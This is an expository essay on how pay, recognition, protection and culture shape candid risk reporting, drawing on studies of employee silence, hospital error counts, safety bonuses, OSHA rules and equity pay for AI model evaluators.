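# Effects of Recognition and Incentives on Compliance and Candid Risk Reporting in Organisations

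## What is candid risk reporting, and why do people hold back?

Candid risk reporting means disclosing a risk, error or failure promptly, and without playing it down, to people who can act on it. Examples include a nurse telling the ward manager about a wrong dose and an engineer warning a programme director that a seal may fail in the cold. Organisations that run dangerous or complicated technology depend on such reporting because their managers, boards and regulators see very little of the work first-hand. Psychologists and management researchers have spent more than half a century studying why people hold back bad news.

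Candour differs from compliance, which means doing what a law, policy or safety procedure requires. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, because the cold might make the booster seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use this case, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still end in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that three cases cannot show how often this happens. People can also be candid without complying, as when a technician skips a required step and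 reports it within the hour.

An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline or the board. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel inside or outside the organisation, so some internal reports are also whistleblowing. In public disclosures, the company decides what to tell outsiders. It can only disclose what its managers know, so if staff keep quiet, it may publish a sincere but badly wrong account of its risks. Some of the most useful reports concern near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. These are also the easiest to keep quiet about, because nobody was hurt and nobody is asking about them.

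Employers and governments can use pay, recognition, protection or culture to get people to say more. Pay comes in two forms with very different effects. An outcome-based incentive depends on a result, such as a quarter with no recorded incident, while a report-based incentive pays for the report itself. Recognition is praise, thanks or an award with little or no cash value. Protection shields the reporter from retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, exclusion and loss of pay. Culture is the vaguest of the four. Any of them can backfire. A reward can weaken the motive a person already had, an effect known as crowding out, and a bonus for a clean record may lead people to stop recording incidents rather than prevent them. A fall in recorded failures can therefore mean that fewer things go wrong or that people are less honest about them, so it matters to ask about each separately. The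 stronger evidence comes from field experiments and from natural experiments, in which a real change in rules or circumstances lets a researcher compare before with after, or the people affected with the people unaffected.

Writers on culture use several similar-sounding terms. Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Psychological safety is narrower. It is a team's shared belief that nobody will hold it against a member who speaks up. Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher best known for work on the idea, describes it in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* as a climate in which speaking up is "enabled and expected", and denies that it means relaxing standards. In a just culture, the organisation punishes recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. Somebody still has to judge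 which of these occurred, and a person thinking of reporting has to guess that judgement in advance. A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents; aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples.

### The reporter's choice

Take an employee who has noticed something wrong and is wondering whether to mention it. A simple model has the employee report if

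pV + R > qL + e

Here p is the chance that the report changes something, V is what that change is worth to the reporter, and R is any reward. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation, L is the harm retaliation would do to the reporter, and e is the effort of reporting, including the forms, meetings and time involved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.2 and V is $10,000, so the expected benefit of reporting is $2,000. If q is 0.02, L is $500,000 (a lost job and a damaged career) and e is $200, the expected cost is $10,000 plus $200, which is $8,200 more than the expected benefit. This is true even though the employee has a 98% chance of avoiding that loss.

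A reward of $1,000 leaves the employee $7,200 short. Cutting q, the chance of retaliation, from 0.02 to 0.002 would alone reduce the expected cost to $1,200 and make reporting worth $800 to the employee. If management instead guaranteed that every report would lead to a fix, raising p to 1, the benefit would rise to $10,000 and the employee would still be $200 short. At these values, taking one percentage point off the chance of retaliation is worth $5,000 to the reporter, compared with $100 for adding one percentage point to the chance of being heeded.

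That follows from setting L at fifty times V, and it is just as easy to construct an opposite case. A worker who faces no danger (q = 0) but sees only a 1% chance of change expects $100 of value from a report that takes $200 worth of effort. That worker also keeps quiet, and legal protection will not change that. Effort can matter a lot when small anomalies are frequent. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators at Three Mile Island got into the habit of handling routine anomalies informally because nobody could treat each one as a potential crisis.

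V is also what the fix is worth to the *reporter*. If the fault would cost the company $5 million, the report has an expected value of $1 million to the company and $2,000 to the only person who can make it. Most schemes that organisations try are attempts to shrink that difference. A report-based payment raises R, and protection lowers q and L. Recognition raises R slightly and may also raise p by suggesting that somebody is listening. An outcome-based bonus instead adds a cost to the right-hand side, because the reporter and the reporter's colleagues lose the bonus once the incident is recorded.

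The model leaves out several reasons why people report or stay silent. Some people report at an expected loss because they think it is their duty. Loyalty to the patients or passengers at risk can encourage reporting, while loyalty to the colleague who made the mistake can discourage it. The inequality also assumes no penalty for silence, but an employee may worry about what happens if the fault comes out later, along with the fact that they knew.

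The model also leaves out doubt about whether the risk is real. This may be its most serious omission, since early warnings are usually ambiguous. If the employee thinks there is a 50% chance of being mistaken, and a false alarm brings no benefit, the expected benefit halves to $1,000. Even with q down at 0.002, reporting again falls short of being worthwhile, this time by $200. The $1,000 reward that was useless before would now be enough to make up the difference. If the model is even roughly right, whether a reward works depends on how frightened people already are.

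### What people keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had not taken to their bosses. The interviewees were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and similar fields. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%), ethical or fairness issues (20%), and harassment or abuse (17.5%).

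The interviewees gave these reasons, most of them more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
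| Harm to somebody else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Retaliation in the ordinary sense, losing a job or a promotion, ranks well down the table, below worries about what colleagues would think. Milliken and colleagues offer an admittedly speculative explanation for why people fear a mere label so much. Once people see someone as a complainer, they interpret that person's later behaviour in the same light and stop sharing information and cooperating, until the job itself becomes hard to do. If that is right, anti-retaliation law can forbid dismissals but can do little about most of L, such as colleagues quietly leaving someone out of conversations.

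Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that co-workers knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own bad experiences, and others from watching colleagues. One woman in financial services knew that a colleague had already raised the matter with the boss and been brusquely refused, so she concluded that she would only lose by trying. This is the chilling effect, in which people stay silent because of what they saw happen to someone who spoke up, and a single act of retaliation raises q for everyone who hears about it.

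The study's participants were 40 MBA students who volunteered to talk about speaking up, so the 85% figure is not a reliable estimate for workplaces in general, or for nuclear operators or pilots. The study is better evidence of the kinds of reasons people have for holding back. It also bears directly on the inequality, because Milliken and colleagues compare the decision their participants described to a calculation of subjective expected utility, but add that this comparison leaves out emotion. A frightened person more easily recalls things that confirm the fear and so may overestimate the danger, and the decision depends on q as the employee perceives it.

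Some of what goes on there may not be calculation at all. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees, at every level of a large multinational technology company, about times when they did and did not speak up. The employees held back bad news, as expected, but they also held back ideas for improvement that the company would presumably have liked to hear. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, trace this to beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's digest of the paper, lists five:

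- The boss identifies with current practice, so criticism of the practice is criticism of the boss.
- Nobody should speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't bypass the boss.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the speaker.

Three further studies used surveys to measure how common such beliefs are and to test whether they help predict silence. The beliefs did help predict silence, even after accounting for personality, attitudes and working conditions. People can hold these beliefs without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky simply because it seems out of place.

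These beliefs persist because people stop testing them. Detert and Edmondson suggest that most of us learn them early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, think that workplaces teach them too. Among 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, they found that teams and whole organisations share such beliefs, and that the shared beliefs help to explain people's motives for silence even after allowing for how open the manager and the organisation seem. They did not track the beliefs over time, so silent teams may develop the beliefs to explain their silence. Either way, people who never speak up don't find out what would have happened if they had, so an employer who actually cuts q from 0.02 to 0.002 may see no change for a long time.

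People may stay silent because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is futile, and these are different problems. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that how much people speak up is associated with their belief that it has an impact, while how much they withhold is associated with psychological safety. According to the research digest Psych Safety, these findings are based on a meta-analysis of 162 papers and a subsequent six-month panel study. A person either shares or withholds any one piece of information, but over six months the same person can make a dozen suggestions and still withhold the one fact that would get a colleague fired. A company that receives many suggestions therefore learns very little from that count about how much its employees withhold.

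Whether fear or a sense of futility more often keeps people silent probably varies from place to place. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, worries about labels and relationships each came up more often than futility. An article from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, cites later evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them among healthcare workers, which point to a sense of powerlessness. This is consistent with both explanations, because someone without power is easy to punish and to ignore.

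### Bad news in software projects

Software projects are a good setting for studying how people soften the truth rather than withhold it, because someone has to report on the project's status even when the news is bad. Psychologists call the general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect", and Milliken and colleagues review evidence that hierarchy strengthens it. Subordinates trim the negative parts of what they report to their superiors. They seem to do so most when they want promotion or distrust their boss, though the findings on this are inconsistent.

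Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith and two co-authors drew on 14 of their own studies to write *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* for MIT Sloan Management Review. The article opens with HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. The $630 million project launched on 1 October 2013 and was very hard to use for weeks. Some members of Congress said they had heard as late as September that it was on track. Yet an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April.

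Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested what drives this reluctance with an experiment that varied two features of a troubled project: how much damage would follow if the person kept quiet, and how much wrongdoing the person had observed. They measured reluctance to report inside the organisation separately from reluctance to report outside it, and found somewhat different patterns for the two. The study also examined duty, which the inequality omits. Participants who thought that the news ought to be reported upwards felt more responsible for passing it on internally, but feeling responsible may not lead a person to report. In the original study, participants who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, whereas in a near-exact replication by other researchers they were more reluctant.

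Later experiments looked at other parts of the situation. Keil, Smith and colleagues, in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, studied the organisation's climate and information asymmetry, which is roughly whether the boss could find out some other way. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, had people in the United States and South Korea role-play a troubled project. The exercise centred on an opportunity to shift the blame, on the theory that saving face matters everywhere but takes different forms. Such experiments can show which circumstances make people more or less willing to speak, but not how many would speak if their careers were really at stake.

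Part of the problem is that managers can be reluctant to hear bad news, which researchers who study software projects call the "deaf effect". *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) used another role-play to study when it occurs. A manager who ignores bad news lowers p in the inequality for everyone who has tried reporting it once. This can happen even when people speak up, as the *Challenger* engineers were candid and HealthCare.gov had its warning six months early. Barkett and colleagues suspect something similar at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, where several safety researchers have left and publicly complained that products came before safety.

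### Why a count of reports is hard to read

Suppose an organisation tries one of the four means and the number of reports doubles. Is that good news? The count alone can't settle it, because

reports = events × detection × willingness

where detection is the share of events that somebody notices and willingness is the share of noticed events that somebody reports. Take a unit with 100 errors in a year, whose staff notice half of them and report a fifth of what they notice. It files 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 reports. A second unit has 60 errors, notices 80% and reports three quarters of those, which makes 60 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 36. The safer unit looks more than three times as dangerous. Its reporting rate, the share of actual events that is reported, is 60%, against 10% in the other. Under-reporting, the gap between what happened and what people reported, is 24 events in the safer unit and 90 in the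 more dangerous one.

Management sees only the 10 and the 36. A unit with 360 errors and the poor habits of the first would also file 36 reports, and nothing in the number would tell it apart from the safe one. If a manager in the first unit starts shouting at people and willingness halves, reports drop from 10 to 5, which on a chart looks like a 50% improvement in safety. (The formula is itself a simplification. It ignores duplicate reports and false alarms, and it treats the three factors as separate, although people who talk freely about mistakes probably notice more of them.)

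Real gaps can be far larger than these. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found a thousand medication errors for every one that staff reported, and another in which computerised monitoring found 81 for every one found by self-reporting. When reporting rates are that low, a modest change in staff's willingness to report can affect the count more than a real change in safety. *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* compared hospitals and found that two had nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. Those differences could reflect the quality of care, how well errors were detected, how honestly staff reported them, or any mixture of these.

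Edmondson found this problem by accident in a 1996 study meant to show that better-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study, which covered eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable and potential drug injuries per thousand patient days, and the totals ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 across the units. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about how their unit worked.

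Contrary to expectation, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Detected errors were also positively correlated with the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74) and the unit's perceived performance (0.76). The association grew slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients don't appear to explain it.

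Edmondson's explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. The best support comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with coaching. Errors also found in chart review, where willingness should matter less, correlated only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Drug injuries that involved no human error, and that nobody would have had a reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit that was clearly out of place.

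Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error said she felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson stresses that these units were in the same hospitals, so if a chief executive asks whether the hospital has an open culture, the answer will vary from ward to ward.

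With only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the contrast with 0.79 is only suggestive. The survey's measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with detected errors, which fell short of the study's threshold for significance. Edmondson says the data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones, and so cannot show that the open units were safer. They may have been no safer than the others, or even somewhat less safe.

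Good units do not always have higher counts, either. A *Systematic review* of nurses' safety attitudes found six studies that looked at medication errors, and in four of them better attitudes went with fewer errors. Most of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, which are affected by their willingness to report them. But one used incident records and also found fewer errors in units with a stronger safety culture. The formula allows for both higher and lower counts in good units. Good leadership should reduce events and increase willingness to report them, so the recorded total rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

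## Does pay tied to good results make people hide failures?

If the hospitals in Edmondson's study had paid ward managers for low error counts, most of the money would have gone to the wards where staff talked least about their mistakes. Many employers do reward low counts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed manufacturers in 2010 and published the results in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). About 22% of the manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury or illness, as did 45% of those with 250 or more workers. Nearly three quarters of the employers with such schemes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries at all.

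Customers may be part of the reason. Some companies ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before signing a contract. Among contract manufacturers whose customers asked, 38% had an outcome-based scheme, compared with 13% of the rest.

### Paying for one task out of several

Standard economic models implied that employers should pay for measured results much more often than they do. One reason they don't, according to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), is that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. The paper's example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills, which the tests didn't cover. The opponents thought a flat salary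 would do less damage.

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Call the whole list of efforts t, and the personal cost of making them C(t). The employer gains B(t) from this effort but may be unable to observe it. The employer does observe some measures,

x = μ(t) + ε

where μ(t) is the effect of effort on the measures and ε is random noise. Pay is a fixed wage plus a rate α for each measure, so the worker picks the t that makes αμ(t) − C(t) as large as possible. The employer's gain, B(t), appears nowhere in that expression. The worker puts effort wherever it moves a paid measure most cheaply, whether or not this does the employer any good.

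The employer has to set α with this in mind, and must also compensate a cautious worker for an income that depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for the same attention, the harder it is to measure one of them, the weaker the bonus on the others should be. A fixed wage can be the best contract even if one task has an excellent measure. (This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as most salaried employees do.)

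The model also allows for effort that improves the measured result but achieves nothing else, such as manipulating the accounts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who tried to improve their performance rating in 1989 by giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. Safety records can be manipulated in a similar way, because an organisation can reduce its recorded injuries either by preventing injuries or by not recording them.

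### A $1,000 bonus

Suppose a worker gets $1,000 for every quarter without a recorded incident and has a 30% chance of an incident in an ordinary quarter. Taking extra care for the whole quarter lowers that chance to 25%, which raises the expected bonus by $50 (5% of $1,000). If an incident happens anyway, the worker can still get the full $1,000 by hiding it.

Hiding incidents also undermines the incentive to be careful. A worker who can always hide an incident collects the bonus whether or not one happens, so being careful adds nothing to their pay. If hiding works nine times out of ten, the extra care is worth 0.05 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $5 to the worker.

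If 100 such workers all take extra care and report honestly, incidents fall from 30 to 25 a quarter and the record improves by 17%. If nobody takes extra care and half of the incidents go unreported, recorded incidents fall to 15, a 50% improvement, although 30 still occur. A head office comparing two sites on these figures would tell the safer site to copy the one that underreports.

The employer could punish concealment. If one hidden incident in twenty is discovered, hiding one is worth $950 on average, so the penalty would have to exceed $19,000 to deter someone who cares only about money. People also care about getting medical treatment, which is a good reason to expect them to hide sprains and bruises much more often than amputations.

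A team bonus makes this worse. If each member of a crew of ten gets $1,000 when the whole crew has a clean quarter, reporting a sprained wrist costs the injured worker $1,000 and the other nine $9,000 between them. Meanwhile, if extra care by all ten lowers the crew's chance of an incident from 0.30 to 0.25, each person's share of that reduction is about 0.005, which is worth $5 to that person. Experts whom GAO interviewed also expected team rewards to create pressure not to report. Reporting annoys nine coworkers, and worries about relationships were a common reason for silence in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues.

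### What studies of injury reporting have found

The evidence is much less clear than the theory. GAO looked for American studies published between 2001 and 2011 and found six that evaluated safety incentive schemes. Three found that injury rates fell, but none of those three measured the schemes' effect on reporting, so they can't show whether the schemes prevented injuries or led workers to hide them. Only one of the three distinguished rewards for safe behaviour from bonuses for low injury counts. It found that injury rates fell with the behaviour rewards, but found no effect for the bonuses.

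Only two of the six studies examined reporting, and neither found any relationship with the schemes. One studied rewards for behaviour, which give people little reason to hide an injury. The other studied outcome-based bonuses, but it relied on nurses in two states to estimate how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. GAO's only direct evidence on whether these bonuses suppress reports was therefore one survey of nurses' impressions. Experts told GAO that one obstacle to studying this is getting access to medical records, which researchers need to find workers who were hurt but did not report it.

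*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) describes an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices at three union training programmes in and around Chicago, southern Illinois and St Louis. Of those approached, 85% took part. Fewer than half thought that workers on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and 31% thought they did so rarely or never. The researchers then used ratios to compare sites with and without various policies. A ratio above 1 means that apprentices on sites with the policy were more likely to say that injuries were usually reported.

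| Policy on the current site | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to individuals for no injury | 1.23 | 1.04–1.46 |
| Reward to the group for few reported injuries | 1.26 | 1.03–1.53 |
| Reward to supervisors for few reported injuries | 1.00 | 0.75–1.33 |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for being injured | 0.51 | 0.34–0.78 |
| Drug testing after an injury | 1.14 | 0.99–1.30 |

Rewards for workers were associated with slightly more reporting, the opposite of what the $1,000 example predicts. On sites that punished injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that reporting was usual, compared with 48% on other sites.

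The association between prizes and more reporting does not show that prizes make carpenters more candid. Sites that gave prizes were also more likely to coach workers on safe behaviour, which was itself associated with more reporting. A large contractor with a proper safety department may well do both, and the study did not adjust for combinations of policies. Lipscomb and colleagues stress that these are associations, and that the lack of a harmful association does not show that the schemes had no effect. One apprentice described the usual bargain as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days," while another thought that prizes were the only thing that worked.

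Reviews can easily omit caveats like these. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 American studies, in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. Its summary table lists safety incentives as helping reporting, based only on the carpenters' survey.

*Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) reports survey replies from 135 union plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 36 of whom had ever failed to report an injury. When asked why, 26 said the injury was small, nine feared that contractors would not hire them again, and five wanted the safety bonus. Only one worried about costing co-workers their bonus, so peer pressure over bonuses, which seems strong in theory, barely appeared in these replies. But the paper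 gives no figure for how many of the 36 had a bonus to lose, and only 22% of the people who received the questionnaire returned it.

The same paper describes a study of manufacturing workers by Pransky and colleagues that found much heavier under-reporting. In a survey, 30% of workers said that an injury had led to lost time or restricted duties, yet only 5% had an injury in the official log. Interviews with managers showed that goals for the number of recordable injuries were unrealistic, and the researchers concluded that the incentive scheme had discouraged accurate reporting. This is probably the most direct evidence against such schemes in any of these studies. However, the study included no comparison with similar workplaces that had no scheme, and workers gave many other reasons for not reporting injuries, such as thinking that pain was part of the job.

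Tahira Probst's work on safety climate (roughly, how seriously workers think their employer takes safety) uses a better measure. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti studied contractors building a large semiconductor factory, where a single insurance programme covered the site. Moore and colleagues explain that this let Probst's team compare injuries known to the insurer with injuries in each company's official log. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a positive one. At those rates, if two companies had the same number of injuries, the one with the positive climate would log about 2.8 times as many.

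This is also a correlation, and it concerns a different kind of underreporting. On its page about Probst's laboratory, Washington State University distinguishes workers who don't tell their employer from employers who don't tell the regulator. The insurer already knew about these injuries, so companies rather than workers were presumably responsible for most of the 81%. An outcome-based bonus could encourage managers to hide injuries from the regulator just as easily as it could encourage workers to hide them from their employer.

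Together, the surveys suggest that fear of punishment or of losing work silences more people than the wish for a prize does. This fits the invented numbers in the model of the reporter's choice, where the loss of a $1,000 bonus is only a tenth as large as the expected cost of retaliation. Bonuses should do the most damage to reporting where people aren't otherwise afraid, or where the bonus is very large.

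The schemes seem to change behaviour, but it is less clear whether they prevent injuries. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* reviews earlier studies, most of which found that money promotes safe behaviour more than other rewards do, although the effect fades. But *How Does Leadership in Safety Management Affect Employees' Safety Performance?* surveyed Chinese mining enterprises and found that incentives were only indirectly associated with compliance and not significantly associated with accidents.

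Lipscomb and colleagues describe the most encouraging example, a university building project in Colorado. Workers and supervisors both received rewards for low injury numbers, but managers also penalised failure to report and removed hazards where they could. The site recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones. Concealment does not easily explain this pattern, because people who hide injuries start with the minor ones. It is not known how much the rewards contributed to the pattern.

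### Network Rail and Transocean

The ratio of minor to serious injuries also helped to expose under-reporting at Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Employers at the time had to report any injury that kept a worker off normal duties for more than three days. The rail regulator was concerned that Network Rail reported so few of these compared with major injuries such as fractures. In a review published in 2011, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries to Network Rail's staff and contractors had gone unreported over five years.

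The board blamed pressure, both real and perceived, and in some cases fear. Network Rail used an accident frequency rate as a performance measure, and a scheme called Safety 365 rewarded staff for going a year without an accident. Contractors worried that a bad record would lose them work. Even without anyone ordering a cover-up, each person who decided that a sore back wasn't worth reporting improved the figures slightly, and the next year's figures then had to match them. The effect of the awards can't be separated from the effects of the targets and the contractors' fears, because all three were present at the same time.

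Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", as measured by its rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' annual cash bonuses, and they received about two thirds of the target amount for safety. The year before, the company had withheld executive bonuses after four deaths. After a public outcry, the executives said they would donate the safety part of their 2010 bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

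The statement to shareholders may well have been accurate. A recordable incident rate is the number of incidents per 200,000 hours worked. In a company with 18,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, nine deaths add 9 ÷ 180 = 0.05 to the rate. If the rate is otherwise 0.80, a drop of about 6% in other recordable injuries, such as cuts and sprains, offsets the deaths. Transocean's executives could therefore earn a safety bonus without anyone hiding failures, because the measure that determined it had very little to do with blowouts. This is the original form of the multitask problem, in which the company rewards a measured task, preventing slips and falls, but not the unmeasured task of preventing explosions.

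BP had an earlier disaster of this sort in March 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. Again, the bonuses and the fear were both present, so their effects are hard to separate, and the panel's finding is about the fear.

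### Which schemes are allowed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, uses employers' injury records to decide which sites to inspect, so it has its own reason to worry about bonuses for clean records. In 2011 it banned outcome-based schemes at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with good safety systems from routine inspections. OSHA officials in one region told GAO that almost 20% of participants there were breaking the ban.

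A 2016 OSHA rule applied much more widely. It prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for reporting an injury, and OSHA explained that withholding a bonus because of a report could count as retaliation. Many employers took this as a ban on outcome-based bonuses, but OSHA clarified in an October 2018 memorandum that employers may pay bonuses for low injury rates if the scheme doesn't discourage reporting. If the bonus is large, telling employees that they are free to report may not be enough. OSHA suggested adding rewards for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, or a way to check whether employees are willing to report.

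Under the 2018 reading, the $1,000 quarterly bonus would probably be lawful if the employer took such precautions, but the precautions might not stop workers from hiding incidents. A worker who has attended a training session still gains $1,000 by hiding an incident, though a serious check on willingness to report might raise the chance of being caught.

OSHA has been more consistent about which rewards it favours. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of OSHA's examples: T-shirts for members of safety committees, modest rewards for suggestions and a party when the whole company completes its safety training.

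In their book *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue that companies facing major hazards should stop relying on injury rates and tie managers' bonuses to the work of controlling those hazards. A drilling company, for example, could pay bonuses for testing blowout preventers on schedule or dealing promptly with faults found in audits. A manager paid this way would not earn a bigger bonus by hiding an injury. Boeing made a related change to its bonus plan in 2024.

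Paying managers for activities seems better than paying them for good results, because false claims about activities are easier to check. An inspector can examine a valve that a manager claims to have tested, but can't investigate an injury they have never heard about. Managers can still game activities by testing equipment on schedule but badly, or by closing audit findings without fixing much, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of bonus in a hazardous industry.

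### Shares and silence

Shares and stock options are also outcome-based pay, with the company's value as the outcome. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so it becomes worthless if the market price falls below that level and stays there. Exposing a fraud tends to cause such a lasting fall.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, examined whether companies take advantage of this. They compared companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies, and with the same companies in surrounding years. The accused companies granted more options to ordinary employees during the misreporting. Those that granted more were more likely to avoid a whistleblower's allegation.

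This fits the idea that stock options keep employees quiet, but other explanations are possible. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay people. Employees at a fast-growing company may also be less suspicious, or less unhappy, for reasons unrelated to their options. The study can't show what any particular employee knew and chose not to report. It also concerns accounting fraud, where the company is nearly certain to suffer if the fraud is exposed.

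AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, including some who assess whether a new model is safe to release. Since at least 2024, people worried about AI risk have proposed paying these evaluators entirely in cash, because those who own shares could lose money by reporting a problem. For example, an evaluator with $3 million of the company's shares would lose $150,000 if a problem they found stopped a release and the share price fell by 5% as a result.

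In the model of the reporter's choice, this loss is part of V, the value of the change that a report brings about, because it happens only if the company acts on the warning. If V was $10,000 before, the loss lowers it to −$140,000. The expected benefit of reporting is then −$28,000 if there is a 0.2 chance that the company listens, and −$140,000 if the company is certain to listen. This evaluator therefore has more reason to stay quiet as the company gets better at acting on warnings. Paying the evaluator in cash would return V to $10,000.

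Splitting up the jobs in this way is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, which is to give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. Building a popular product is easier to measure than correctly judging that a model is dangerous.

Some objections to paying evaluators in cash are practical. Equity lets a company conserve cash, though evaluators are few, so paying only them in cash would add little cost compared with paying everyone that way. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. People might avoid the role, or find it hard to move in and out of it, if their colleagues were getting rich on shares.

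Another objection is that equity makes warnings more credible. This is plausible for the warnings people give, since colleagues have reason to listen to somebody who gives up a fortune to say that a release should stop. Evaluators with the same pay as everybody else may also seem like part of the team, while a separate group on separate pay is easier to dismiss. But the objection doesn't address the warnings people withhold, or those they talk themselves out of because a more comfortable reading of the evidence is available. It would also be strange for a company to design its risk assessment so that a warning carries weight only when it financially ruins the person giving it.

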